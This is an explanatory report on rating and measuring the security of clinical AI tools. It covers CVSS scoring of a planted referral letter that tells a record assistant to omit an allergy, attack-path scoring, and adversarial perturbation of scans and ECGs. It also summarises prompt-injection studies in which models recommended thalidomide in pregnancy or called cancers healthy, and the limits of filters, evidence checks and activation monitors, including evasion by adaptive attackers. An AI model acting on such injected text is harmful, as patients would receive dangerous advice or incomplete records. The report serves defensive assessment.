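The base score is E plus impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

The referral letter with the hidden instruction to leave out an allergy does serious damage to integrity and affects nothing else, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The sender can send it over a network and needs no account or special conditions, but a clinician has to ask for a summary. E is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84, and the total rounds up to 6.5, which is medium. If the assistant summarises every new letter automatically, no clinician has to ask, so E rises to 3.89 and the total to 7.5, which is high.

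An analyst could also defend a lower score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), like version 3.1, classifies tricking a user into opening a malicious document as local access, even if the document came by email. Classifying the referral letter the same way gives an E of 1.83 and a total of 5.5. The same letter could therefore score 5.5, 6.5 or 7.5, depending on how the hospital set up the assistant and how the analyst reads the definitions.

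Professional analysts disagree about ordinary flaws too. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards agency NIST runs, compares its own analysts' scoring with that of the organisations that report flaws. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for ICS-CERT* (2026) covers 40 flaws scored by the US government's team for industrial control systems. The two sides agreed on 238 of 320 factor values, or 74.4%. One disagreement was about whether the attacker needed an account.

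The formula comes from expert opinion. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports that the group that maintains CVSS sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity, chose a range of scores for each level, and built an equation to fit those ranges. Mell and colleagues later asked 12 members of the group to compare 66 combinations of factor values, which cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the nearest scores fully consistent with the experts' combined judgments.

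That is a good fit to opinions about severity, but Mell and colleagues did not compare the scores with how often attackers use the flaws. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also warns that base scores measure severity, not risk.

### MITRE's rubric for medical devices

CVSS was awkward for medical devices because its designers made it for office and business computer systems. Under a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), MITRE wrote a guide to using it in health care, *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), with help from manufacturers, hospitals, security specialists and the FDA. Coley and Chase explain that ordinary CVSS guidance doesn't prompt analysts to consider how a device works, where a hospital uses it, or what a flaw could do to a patient.

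The rubric keeps the CVSS formula but replaces the single judgment about each factor with a series of questions. For attack vector, the first question is whether the attacker can use a network or communication link. If the link uses internet protocols, the value is "network". Any other wireless link counts as local access if its range is about ten feet or less, and as a neighbouring network if its range is longer. If there is no link, the next question is whether the attacker has to touch the device. When the analyst doesn't know an answer, the rubric uses the value that gives the highest score.

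Some answers also trigger a warning about a potential impact on patient safety. The warning does not change the score, but it alerts the analyst that the manufacturer may need a separate safety analysis to decide whether it must report the problem to the FDA. Coley and Chase also advise against leaving the job to one person. They want a group whose members understand security, device engineering, harm to patients, clinical routines and hospital IT.

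The rubric's working group found no clear way to lower a device's CVSS base score for being on a separate part of the hospital's network. An image reader behind several firewalls can therefore get the same attack vector rating as a public website. Hospitals can account for firewalls in an additional, local score, but the manufacturer's published base score won't reflect them.

According to Chase and Coley, the FDA announced on 20 October 2020 that it had qualified the rubric as a Medical Device Development Tool. This means the FDA accepts the rubric's measurements as scientifically plausible for a stated use. That use is fairly narrow, since the FDA's description, quoted in MITRE's *CVSS Rubric for Medical Devices Calculators*, concerns urgent disclosures of flaws in devices already on the market. The qualification doesn't cover the calculators that other organisations have built from the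 rubric, and it doesn't certify that a device with a low score is secure.

### Version 4.0

FIRST released version 4.0 of CVSS on 1 November 2023. The new version splits the old complexity factor in two. Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to get round, and a new factor, attack requirements, covers conditions that happen to be present, such as the attacker's position between two computers. User interaction has two levels above "none". A clinician who asks for a routine summary of the planted letter would probably count as "passive", while one who first dismisses a security warning would count as "active". Version 4.0 also rates damage beyond the vulnerable system separately, and FIRST includes human safety in those ratings. This suits the allergy letter better than version 3.1, since the worst damage is to the patient.

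The new version has no simple formula like the one for E. It uses a lookup table instead, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws. The analyst's choices fall into six groups, and the combination of groups determines the score.

CVSS versions 3.x and 4.0 both remain in use. NVD's *Status Update, CVSS v4.0 and CISA ADP Support* says that the database displays version 4.0 scores where they exist. ThreatCluster's *Hexnode Introduction of CVSS v4.0 and Retirement of CVSS v2.0* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the NVD has used only versions 3.x and 4.0 to assess new flaws. MITRE's rubric follows version 3.0.

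The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from the group that maintains CVSS, strongly recommends adding local information to a published base score. This could matter a lot for the record assistant, because a hospital that displays allergies straight from the database has good reason to rate the impact of the planted letter lower than a hospital where doctors see only the summary.

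### Scoring a whole path of attack

Coley and Chase tell analysts to score each flaw in isolation, but an attacker often has to use several in turn. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) tries to score the whole sequence by combining CVSS with attack-defence trees. An attack-defence tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, the steps towards it underneath, and defences attached to the steps they make harder.

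Nagaraja and Bahsi's example is a health care assistant much like the record assistant. It answers patients and clinicians, reads the electronic health record, and calls outside tools through an orchestrator, a program that plans tasks and passes them between the model and the tools. They had already used STRIDE to list threats to this system, and they draw one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to them.

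They give each step the exploitability score of a similar published flaw. To combine the scores, they take the highest where the attacker can choose between steps, because the attacker will choose the easiest. Where the attacker needs several steps, in a fixed order or not, they take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. They add impact only once, at the top, because the harm depends on the attacker's goal. A stolen password, for example, is equally easy to use whether the thief wants to change a treatment or read a file.

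For prompt injection, the attacker first needs a foothold, some way of controlling what reaches the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five, all of which work over a network:

| Foothold | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Malware on a user's computer | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Malicious user with a real account | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
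| Stolen key that lets software connect to the assistant | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
| Interception of web traffic | High | None | None | 2.22 |

Any one of these is enough, so the foothold stage scores 3.89.

The second stage is the injection itself. The attacker can type it in directly or hide it in material from a translator, a knowledge base or another tool. Here Nagaraja and Bahsi add a rule of their own. They set the complexity of the injection to whatever complexity most of the footholds have, on the theory that an easy way in usually leaves the attacker in a good position for the next step. Four of the five footholds have low complexity, so the injection does too, and it scores 3.89. The rest of the calculation is short:

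E for the path = min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Base score = 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5 (high)

### Adding defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a defence as a change to one or more of the four factors. For example, strong multi-factor login raises the privileges an attacker needs from low to high, which lowers the score for gaining a foothold with a stolen login from 2.84 to 1.23. Shorter login sessions bring it down to 0.71. But the path's score stays at 3.89 and the total at 7.5, because the attacker can still use malware.

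Protecting users' computers against malware has more effect. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that this protection raises the complexity of the malware foothold from low to high, which lowers its score from 3.89 to 2.22. The easiest remaining footholds are the stolen login and the malicious user, at 2.84 each. Three of the five footholds still have low complexity, so the injection stays at 3.89. The path's score is the lower of the two, 2.84, and the total falls to 6.5.

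They also compare four sets of defences, with cost levels from 1 (a minor change of settings) to 4 (a programme across the whole organisation).

| Defences | Footholds | Injection | Path | Total | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie login sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Strengthen all five footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
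| Put guardrails on prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Strengthen all five footholds and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The guardrails include cleaning unusual characters and keeping instructions in a separate channel from other text. They achieve more than tying sessions to devices and may cost less. Malware protection alone, at level 2, gives the same 6.5 as tying sessions to devices at level 3, because the stolen login and the malicious user limit the benefit of both.

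Human approval is the most expensive item and doesn't improve the score, because the footholds are already at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi would still use it as a last safeguard for serious clinical actions. They consider the unchanged score a useful sign that a hospital may be paying twice for the same reduction. The best place to spend also depends on the branch. On another branch, where the attacker manipulates the orchestrator, second-stage guardrails alone lower the total to 5.3, as low as strengthening everything does.

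The table could mislead a hospital that worries about referral letters. The sender of a letter needs none of the five footholds, since the hospital puts the letter into the record itself. Better defences against all five would leave the letter's score at 6.5. Guardrails would lower it to 5.3 if they did make the injection more complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree includes hidden instructions in outside material, but their score calculation puts every injection behind the same five footholds. An assessor who copied the tree without checking this would probably buy the wrong defences.

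### How far to rely on the scores

Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability (E) to estimate how likely an attack is, but E is not a probability. A path at 3.89 isn't twice as likely to succeed as one at 1.95, and nobody can convert a fall from 7.5 to 5.3 into a number of incidents avoided. E is an especially poor estimate of likelihood for language models, since the same planted text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. In CVSS 4.0, FIRST explicitly excludes the number of attempts from attack complexity. The first goal in the table at the start, at most 1 successful letter in 1,000, has no CVSS equivalent.

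The borrowed scores are another weak point. The foothold stage takes its starting score from malware on a user's computer, which Nagaraja and Bahsi score at 3.89 based on three published flaws. All three are in server software (a VPN gateway, Microsoft SharePoint and a program for remote logins), not in the sort of computer a nurse would use. Malware often gets onto an office computer when somebody opens an attachment. If the analyst marks user interaction as required, the foothold scores 2.84 and the total drops to 6.5, even though the hospital has added no protection.

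Nagaraja and Bahsi answer that no detailed evidence about a system exists early in its design, and that a large public database is better than a guess. Their answer is reasonable, though the database may become less helpful. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) reports that submissions to the public catalogue of flaws grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that NIST can no longer analyse every new entry in detail.

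The rules for combining scores are also debatable. Taking the lowest score gives a path with ten steps at 3.89 the same score as a path with two such steps. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker would complete two steps 25% of the time and ten steps about 0.1% of the time.

The majority rule can produce odder results. Suppose a hospital installs malware protection, which brings the total to 6.5, and then shortens its login sessions. Three of the five footholds now have high complexity, so under the rule the injection does too, and its score falls to 2.22 and the total to 5.9. But neither change hinders a malicious user with a real account, who can still type the same prompts. Nagaraja and Bahsi also choose high complexity in a tie. They call this conservative, but it lowers the score, and a cautious assessor would choose low complexity.

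Detection doesn't raise the score. Two hospitals could get the same score even if one notices a planted instruction within an hour and the other never does. Nagaraja and Bahsi deliberately leave out monitoring, logging and alerts, which they recommend as additional measures, because these limit the damage after an attack but don't make the attack harder to carry out. Leaving them out keeps the meaning of E clear, but a hospital that chose defences by score alone would have no reason to add logging, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its logs.

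CVSS may also be too coarse for attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types, with CVSS and three other systems. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56. Most of the other CVSS factors hardly varied within a type, and only attack complexity differed much between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that language models need their own, more flexible measures.

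Mansour Bahar and Wazan's evidence is weaker than the number of attacks suggests. They had three language models score the attacks, then reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the scores, which tends to hide differences. They checked the approach on nine older flaws and got the official CVSS values for seven, but those values had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. Little variation in the scores also doesn't prove that the scale is bad, since some of the attacks may be about equally severe.

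The final scores vary for some types of attack, such as those that corrupt a model's training data, which ranged from 5.3 to 9.3. The four scoring systems gave different results for one of these attacks, which targeted clinical language models. CVSS rated it medium, DREAD (an older Microsoft scheme) high, and OWASP's risk rating critical, while under the fourth system it required immediate action. A hospital's priorities could therefore depend on which system it uses.

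Nagaraja and Bahsi respond to this study by arguing that similar scores for single attacks become more informative once an assessor combines them into paths. Their own results don't support this very well, because 13 of the 15 branches in their three trees score 7.5 before any defences are added. They attribute the repeated score to their assumptions that every path starts from a network with no protection and that every goal has one kind of high impact. They add that the tree still shows where the weakness lies, and that the useful number is how far the score falls when a hospital adds a defence.

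That last reply is only as sound as its assumptions about defences. Herley makes a similar point about passwords. If "secure" means harder to guess, a longer password is more secure by definition, but that doesn't show that people with longer passwords suffer fewer break-ins. Guardrails lower the path's score from 7.5 to 5.9 because Nagaraja and Bahsi decided that guardrails make an injection more complex. They did not test this by attacking an assistant with and without guardrails. A hospital could do so by giving both versions the same few thousand planted letters and counting the summaries that leave out an allergy. If the two rates were about the same, the lower score would not be justified.

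## How easily can clinical AI be manipulated while in use?

Researchers have run many experiments like the proposed test with planted letters, on tools that read scans, heart traces, surgical video and text. Attack success rates range from near zero to 100%. Some of that spread reflects how well the tools resist attack, but much of it comes from differences in what the attacker could do and what counted as success.

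The experiments cover evasion attacks, which make small numerical changes to an image or signal, and prompt injection, which uses ordinary words.

### Evasion of image readers

Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2019 that medical image classifiers were vulnerable to evasion. The classifiers of that time are long out of date, but Chang and colleagues found in experiments that evasion also works against medical vision-language models, which take both images and text.

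Testers have to limit the size of the attacker's change, δ, since anyone can change a diagnosis by painting over the whole scan. One common limit, ε, applies to each pixel separately. If ε is 2 on a scale of 255 grey levels, no pixel can become more than 2 levels lighter or darker. Another limits the total change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδᵢ²), so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

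Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still gets right after an attack alters them within a set limit. The figure means little unless the limit and the name of the attack are reported with it. It may also overstate how well the model resists manipulation, because a better attack might find changes that the first one missed.

Certified robustness avoids the dependence on one attack. In randomised smoothing, a widely used method, the tester adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than a half. Then no change smaller than

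r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the combined answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and r limits the total change ‖δ‖₂.

With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is 0.58. This means a change spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image can alter each pixel by only 0.0026, less than one grey level out of 255. To be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99, the tester needs 688 runs on that one image, even if every run gives the same answer. The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

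Medical images make defence harder in some ways. Chang and colleagues point out that the difference between a tumour and healthy tissue can depend on very fine pixel patterns, so a small change may be enough to change the diagnosis. Common defences such as compressing or resizing the image can erase the same patterns. But medical images are more uniform than everyday photographs, and an attack can leave statistical traces that a detector might pick up.

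An attacker who can alter a stored scan could also replace it with a healthy person's scan. Making a tiny change instead has the advantage that a radiologist who opens the image sees nothing wrong. If nobody looks at the image, replacing it works just as well, and testing only for evasion would miss that attack.

### Heart traces need different limits

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a curve of the heart's electrical activity over time, and cardiologists read its shape. If an attacker applies the per-pixel limit from image tests to an ECG, the attack tends to push each point up or down by the full amount allowed. According to Chang and colleagues, this produces small square steps that stand out on the curve. Recording devices also filter out some kinds of noise, so part of the attack may never reach the model.

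A realistic limit for ECGs therefore has to restrict the shape of the change as well as its height. One approach, smooth adversarial perturbation, averages each point of the change with its neighbours:

altered trace = x + average over k of (δ ∗ Gₖ),

where x is the original trace, each Gₖ is a bell-shaped set of weights of a different width and ∗ means applying those weights along the trace. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), a study of children with congenital heart disease, uses a different approach. It converts the trace into a compact numerical code, changes the code, and converts it back into a trace. Because the decoder has learned what ECGs look like, the result usually resembles a real one.

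Chang and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and colleagues that used a measure of how similar two curves look to a person. It fooled cardiologists as well as software that classifies heart rhythms. Cardiologists tend to focus on the peaks of a curve and can miss changes in the valleys.

The choice of limit on an attacker's changes can reverse the result of a test. A filter that removes jagged noise would do very well against an image-style attack but might do nothing against a smooth one. *CPR* (2025), a paper on defending ECG models, reports that methods that clean the input often fail against changes that imitate real heart signals. The certified methods give guarantees but require repeated sampling, which could be a problem for a small wearable monitor.

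### Injected instructions in medical advice

Language models can be attacked without such mathematics. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could be made to recommend unsuitable treatments to simulated patients. The 12 scenarios ranged from recommending red ginseng for high blood pressure to recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In each six-turn dialogue, the researchers added hidden instructions to the patient's third message and checked whether the model gave the unsafe advice in turn four.

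The study used two kinds of instruction. One drew on the patient's own details to make a doubtful product sound reasonable. The other supplied invented research or guidelines, and was used in all the most dangerous scenarios. Because the kind of instruction changed along with the level of danger, the study can't show how much either one mattered.

The main experiment tested three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through every scenario three times with the injection and three times without. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), while 4 of the 108 control dialogues contained the unsafe advice. The attack succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 dialogues against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

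Follow-up advice in turn six repeated the manipulated recommendation in 75 of the 108 dialogues. For opioids, this happened in 18 of 36 dialogues, but 10 of the 36 opioid controls also repeated mildly inappropriate advice without any attack, so not all of the errors can be attributed to the attacker.

The results by harm level do not match the list of scenarios. With three models and three runs, each scenario should contribute nine dialogues.

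| Harm level | Scenarios listed | Dialogues expected | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | 36 | 42 of 45 |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 33 of 36 |

The last two results appear to be swapped. Three of the failed attacks were in the thalidomide scenario, which is extremely high harm, and three were in two scenarios about opioids for a cough, which are high harm. Attacks therefore succeeded 42 of 45 times at extremely high harm and 33 of 36 times at high harm. The 91.7% that Lee, Jun and colleagues highlight for the most dangerous scenarios should probably be 93.3%, which barely changes the conclusion.

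An October 2025 test repeated the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, with five attacks on each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five dialogues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. None of the 15 control dialogues contained the unsafe advice.

In this experiment, the attacker controlled code in the patient's browser, such as a malicious extension, which added hidden text to the patient's first message before it left the computer. An attacker with this access could probably also rewrite the model's reply. The extension could display "take thalidomide" under the hospital's logo, so even a model that refused every prompt injection would not protect the patient.

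The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much danger a better model would remove in that situation. It does show that text in the conversation could lead the models to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy. This weakness matters more when an attacker controls only part of the input, such as a referral letter. An attacker working through the browser might also use injection to make the false advice appear in the hospital's own logs, or to make it persist without editing every reply.

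The user can also be the attacker. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models from early 2025 to write convincing medical falsehoods, and tried up to three more times if a model refused. DeepSeek-R1 eventually complied in 49 of 50 cases, and a reasoning version of GPT-4o in 35 of 50. These figures measure how often a model helps someone who wants to spread disinformation to others, so a hospital can't compare them directly with how often a patient who asks an honest question gets a dangerous answer.

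### How much a success rate can show

Five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the true rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵, which is about 2.5% at p = 0.48. Since 2.5% is the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% confidence interval, the five successes in five attempts against GPT-5 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 100%. For the four successes in five attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the interval runs from about 28% to 99%, so the experiment gives no good reason to rank the three models.

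It is just as easy to read too much into a result of zero. A vendor whose product gives no unsafe advice in 15 attack dialogues has not shown that it resists nearly all attacks, because that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. The chance of no unsafe advice in 15 dialogues is (1 − p)¹⁵, which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.22. Some people quote 18% instead, but that is a one-sided 95% limit and shouldn't be compared with the two-sided 48%.

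These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. All 15 attacks on the flagship models used the same scenario. Another thousand runs would show very precisely how often that scenario works but would not test any others.

The same problem affects the larger experiment. Its 108 dialogues consisted of three runs for each of 36 combinations of scenario and model. Treating all the dialogues as independent gives an interval of about 88% to 97%. If the three runs of each combination always agreed, the effective sample would be 36 and the interval about 82% to 98%. The true uncertainty may be greater still, because the models shared 12 scenarios and real attackers are not limited to those.

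### Text hidden in scans and surgical video

Attackers can also write their instructions inside an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used scans, photographs and microscope images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They added an instruction to call the organ healthy, either in the image or in the accompanying prompt. In some versions, the text in the image was tiny or nearly the same colour as its background.

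| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues define attack success as roughly the difference between the two columns, which gives 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Reka Core looks safer by that measure only because it already missed more cancers before the attack, so it could not have scored above 59%. The second column is more useful to an assessor who wants to know what happens to patients.

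Hiding the text made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low-contrast text was much less effective on the two Claude models, perhaps because they couldn't read it reliably. Every patient in the study had cancer, so the results do not show whether the same method could make a model report a tumour in a healthy person.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on eight kinds of task using 100 video clips. The tasks included finding a polyp and noticing a sponge left in the patient. The researchers put misleading text either in the prompt or over the picture.

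| Model | Accuracy without attack | Misleading prompt | Text early in the clip | Text throughout the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |

Zhang and colleagues tested bleeding detection on 10 clips with visible bleeding and 10 without. A false "no bleeding" label cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 100% to 77%, but only to 93% when the label looked like ordinary device information. Disguising the label this way did not weaken its effect on o4-mini-high, whose accuracy was 50% with either version. A false claim that there was bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%.

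Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering. The attack made these intermediate answers worse too, so the researchers conclude that it disrupts the models' perception. The models could also have accepted the label first and then written observations to match it. Under attack, asking for these intermediate answers raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%, so it isn't a dependable defence.

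The attacks in the two studies require different access. Hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on a disc, so an outsider may be able to supply an image with text already in it. To attack live surgical video, an attacker has to get between the camera and the model. From there, the attacker might be able to freeze or replace the video, which would mislead the surgeon as well as the model.

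### Scoring the harm

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a set of standard test cases for medical prompt injection, grades the answer's likely harm from 0 to 4. It reports the share of attacks that reach level 2 (moderate harm or worse) and the share that reach level 3 (severe harm). A simple tally of successes would count an injected instruction that makes the record assistant cite a fake journal the same as one that makes it omit a penicillin allergy.

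Some of the attacks are direct, with the instruction in the user's question. Others are indirect, with the instruction in a document that the model has retrieved, such as a false update to a guideline. These are the results for four of the 13 models, without added defences:

| Model | Direct, level 2+ | Direct, level 3+ | Indirect, level 2+ | Indirect, level 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 66% | 53% | 8% |
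| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 87% | 59% | 38% |
| MedGemma 27B | 75% | 67% | 56% | 27% |
| Meditron 70B | 97% | 94% | 81% | 53% |

Direct attacks that worked usually caused severe harm. Indirect attacks, which use poisoned documents, succeeded about half the time against Qwen 2.5 72B, but few caused severe harm. Qwen and MedGemma were about equally vulnerable to these attacks when measured by moderate harm, but MedGemma's rate of severe harm was more than three times Qwen's, even though its developers trained it for medicine.

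These percentages are imprecise. They move in steps of about 1.5 points, which implies roughly 65 test cases of each kind. Qwen's 8% is about five cases, and a stricter system prompt reduces it to 1.6%, or about one case. The indirect tests also gave the model the poisoned document every time. If a hospital's search tool retrieved that document for only 1 question in 100, the chance of harm per question would be a hundredth of the figure in the table.

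The grading depends on another AI model. Lee, Jang and Choi counted a grade they couldn't parse as unsafe, and only 72.8% of the grades for attacked answers were in a valid format. This is cautious, but it mixes the grader's formatting errors with the tested model's medical errors. Two other AI graders agreed with the main one 75% to 78.5% of the time on whether an indirect attack caused severe harm. Two doctors agreed 97.3% of the time on severe harm, which shows that people can apply the scale consistently but not that the AI grader applies it the way doctors would.

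### Defences that check the evidence

Some developers have several AI agents discuss a patient and reach a joint decision, partly in the hope that the agents will catch each other's errors. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) found that this gives little reliable protection against injected text. Every agent reads the same text, so a majority can reach the same wrong answer.

One study tested eight attacks using 591 medical exam questions. Each attack added a passage supporting a wrong option to the end of the patient's record, and succeeded if it changed a correct answer to that option. Filters that look for instructions did poorly against a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on the wrong treatment, because the note contained no instruction.

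When Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had followed planted text to check that text against the patient's findings, it rejected the text in 84% to 89% of cases. They built a defence on this observation:

1. After the system reaches a decision, a small model sorts each sentence of the record into findings (symptoms, examinations, test results) and judgements (diagnoses, advice, instructions).
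2. A larger model checks whether any judgement supports the decision. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgement with the findings and removes the unsupported ones.
4. If it has removed anything, the system decides again.

| System | No defence | Best earlier defence | Evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents team, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
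| MedAgents team, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents team, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

The check costs about $2 per 1,000 records and changes accuracy on clean records by less than a percentage point. Its more serious drawback is that it can delete good advice. When Sakib and colleagues added a true specialist note, the MDAgents team's accuracy with Qwen rose from 89% to 98% without the check, but reached only 93% with it. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the check, but only to 52% with it. The checking model tends to reject unfamiliar information, so it discards specialist advice in the cases where a doctor would most want it.

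A defence that removes instructions from patient records still accepts every finding as true. If a planted letter tells an AI record assistant to ignore a penicillin allergy, the defence has a good chance of removing the instruction. If the letter instead reports that a skin test ruled out the allergy, the defence keeps the false result as a finding. To catch it, someone would have to check with the clinic that supposedly did the test.

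These rates come from attackers who wrote their text once, without knowing about the defence. In a separate test on 100 cases with Qwen, attackers who knew how the defence worked and targeted one of its steps succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. Attackers who could read each answer and rewrite their text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. A hospital that expected about 4% would greatly underestimate the risk from attackers who can keep rewriting their text.

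Whether an attacker can adapt like this depends on the setting. Someone who sends in a referral letter never sees the AI's summary of it, and can only practise on a similar system. A patient who uses a chatbot sees every answer and can try again immediately, so limiting repeated attempts may help as much as a better filter.

### Defences that limit access

Another approach is to assume that some prompt injections will work and to restrict what they can reach. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) rebuilt an application that writes hospital reports, some of which include a Covid-19 diagnosis. The redesign follows TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the research firm Gartner.

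In the original application, a single agent had all the tools and data, and users could alter its prompts from their browsers. The redesign builds prompts on the server and divides the work among agents that each have only the data and tools for their own step. It also screens requests for suspicious wording and blocks any tool call that is not on an approved list. Kearns tested both versions with five small commercial models, planting text in the patient's data fields and in records that the system retrieves.

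| Attacker's aim | Attacks on each version | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a data field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Extract data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

The redesign stopped almost all attacks that required access the agents no longer had, including all seven leaks of patient records. It barely reduced the success rate of attacks that put false diagnoses in data fields, which fell from 77% to 73%. An agent that writes reports has to read the doctor's notes and state a diagnosis, so a false note can mislead it without any extra permission. Two attacks disguised as a physician's note worked against every model both before and after the redesign.

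Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, so security did not reduce ordinary performance here. The typical report took between 5 and 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and the type of report. Each report cost at most 20% more for four of the models and up to 51% more for the cheapest.

The screening for suspicious wording accounts for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that the redesign stopped, and the list of permitted tools for another 6. Kearns can't attribute the other 31 to a particular control. These results are a reason to be cautious about lowering an attack-path score because a product has a prompt filter.

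Kearns also handles repeated trials more carefully than most. Kearns ran each of the 20 attacks through data fields on all five models. Counting these as 100 separate trials makes the evidence of improvement look very strong (p = 0.0009), but it is much weaker when each attack counts as one unit (p = 0.039). For retrieved records, the improvement is clear either way. However, Kearns wrote the attacks, built the defences and scored the results alone, and did not test attackers who adapt.

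Kearns suggests preventing false diagnoses by copying the dedicated X-ray model's result into the report after the language model has finished, so that planted text can't change the result. Showing the allergy list straight from the database follows the same idea. Nobody has tested the method in this application, and it works only for facts available from another reliable source.

### Detecting an attack inside the model

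Omissions are especially hard to catch because the output contains nothing suspicious. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of omissions in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A second model translated that activity into plain language, and a third read the translation without seeing the original letter.

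Hauke and colleagues hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters so that the summaries would leave out disease. The third model detected a problem in 2 cases from the summaries alone, and two doctors who read a sample of the summaries flagged almost none. The third model detected 49 cases from the translated activity and raised a false alarm on 1 of 50 clean letters.

The monitor did much worse when the attacker wanted the model to recommend a particular drug. In the stealthiest version of the attack, the model recommended the drug in all 50 cases, and the monitor caught 7. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 6 of 50 such attacks and the same number of clean letters, so it did not distinguish between them. To use the monitor, a hospital also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent out their models usually don't provide.

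Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a hospital if attacks are rare. If 1 letter in 10,000 contains an attack and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the rest, staff would get about 200 false alarms for every real attack. A flag could still be useful if it only makes the system show the full letter beside the summary.

### Current models and realistic inputs

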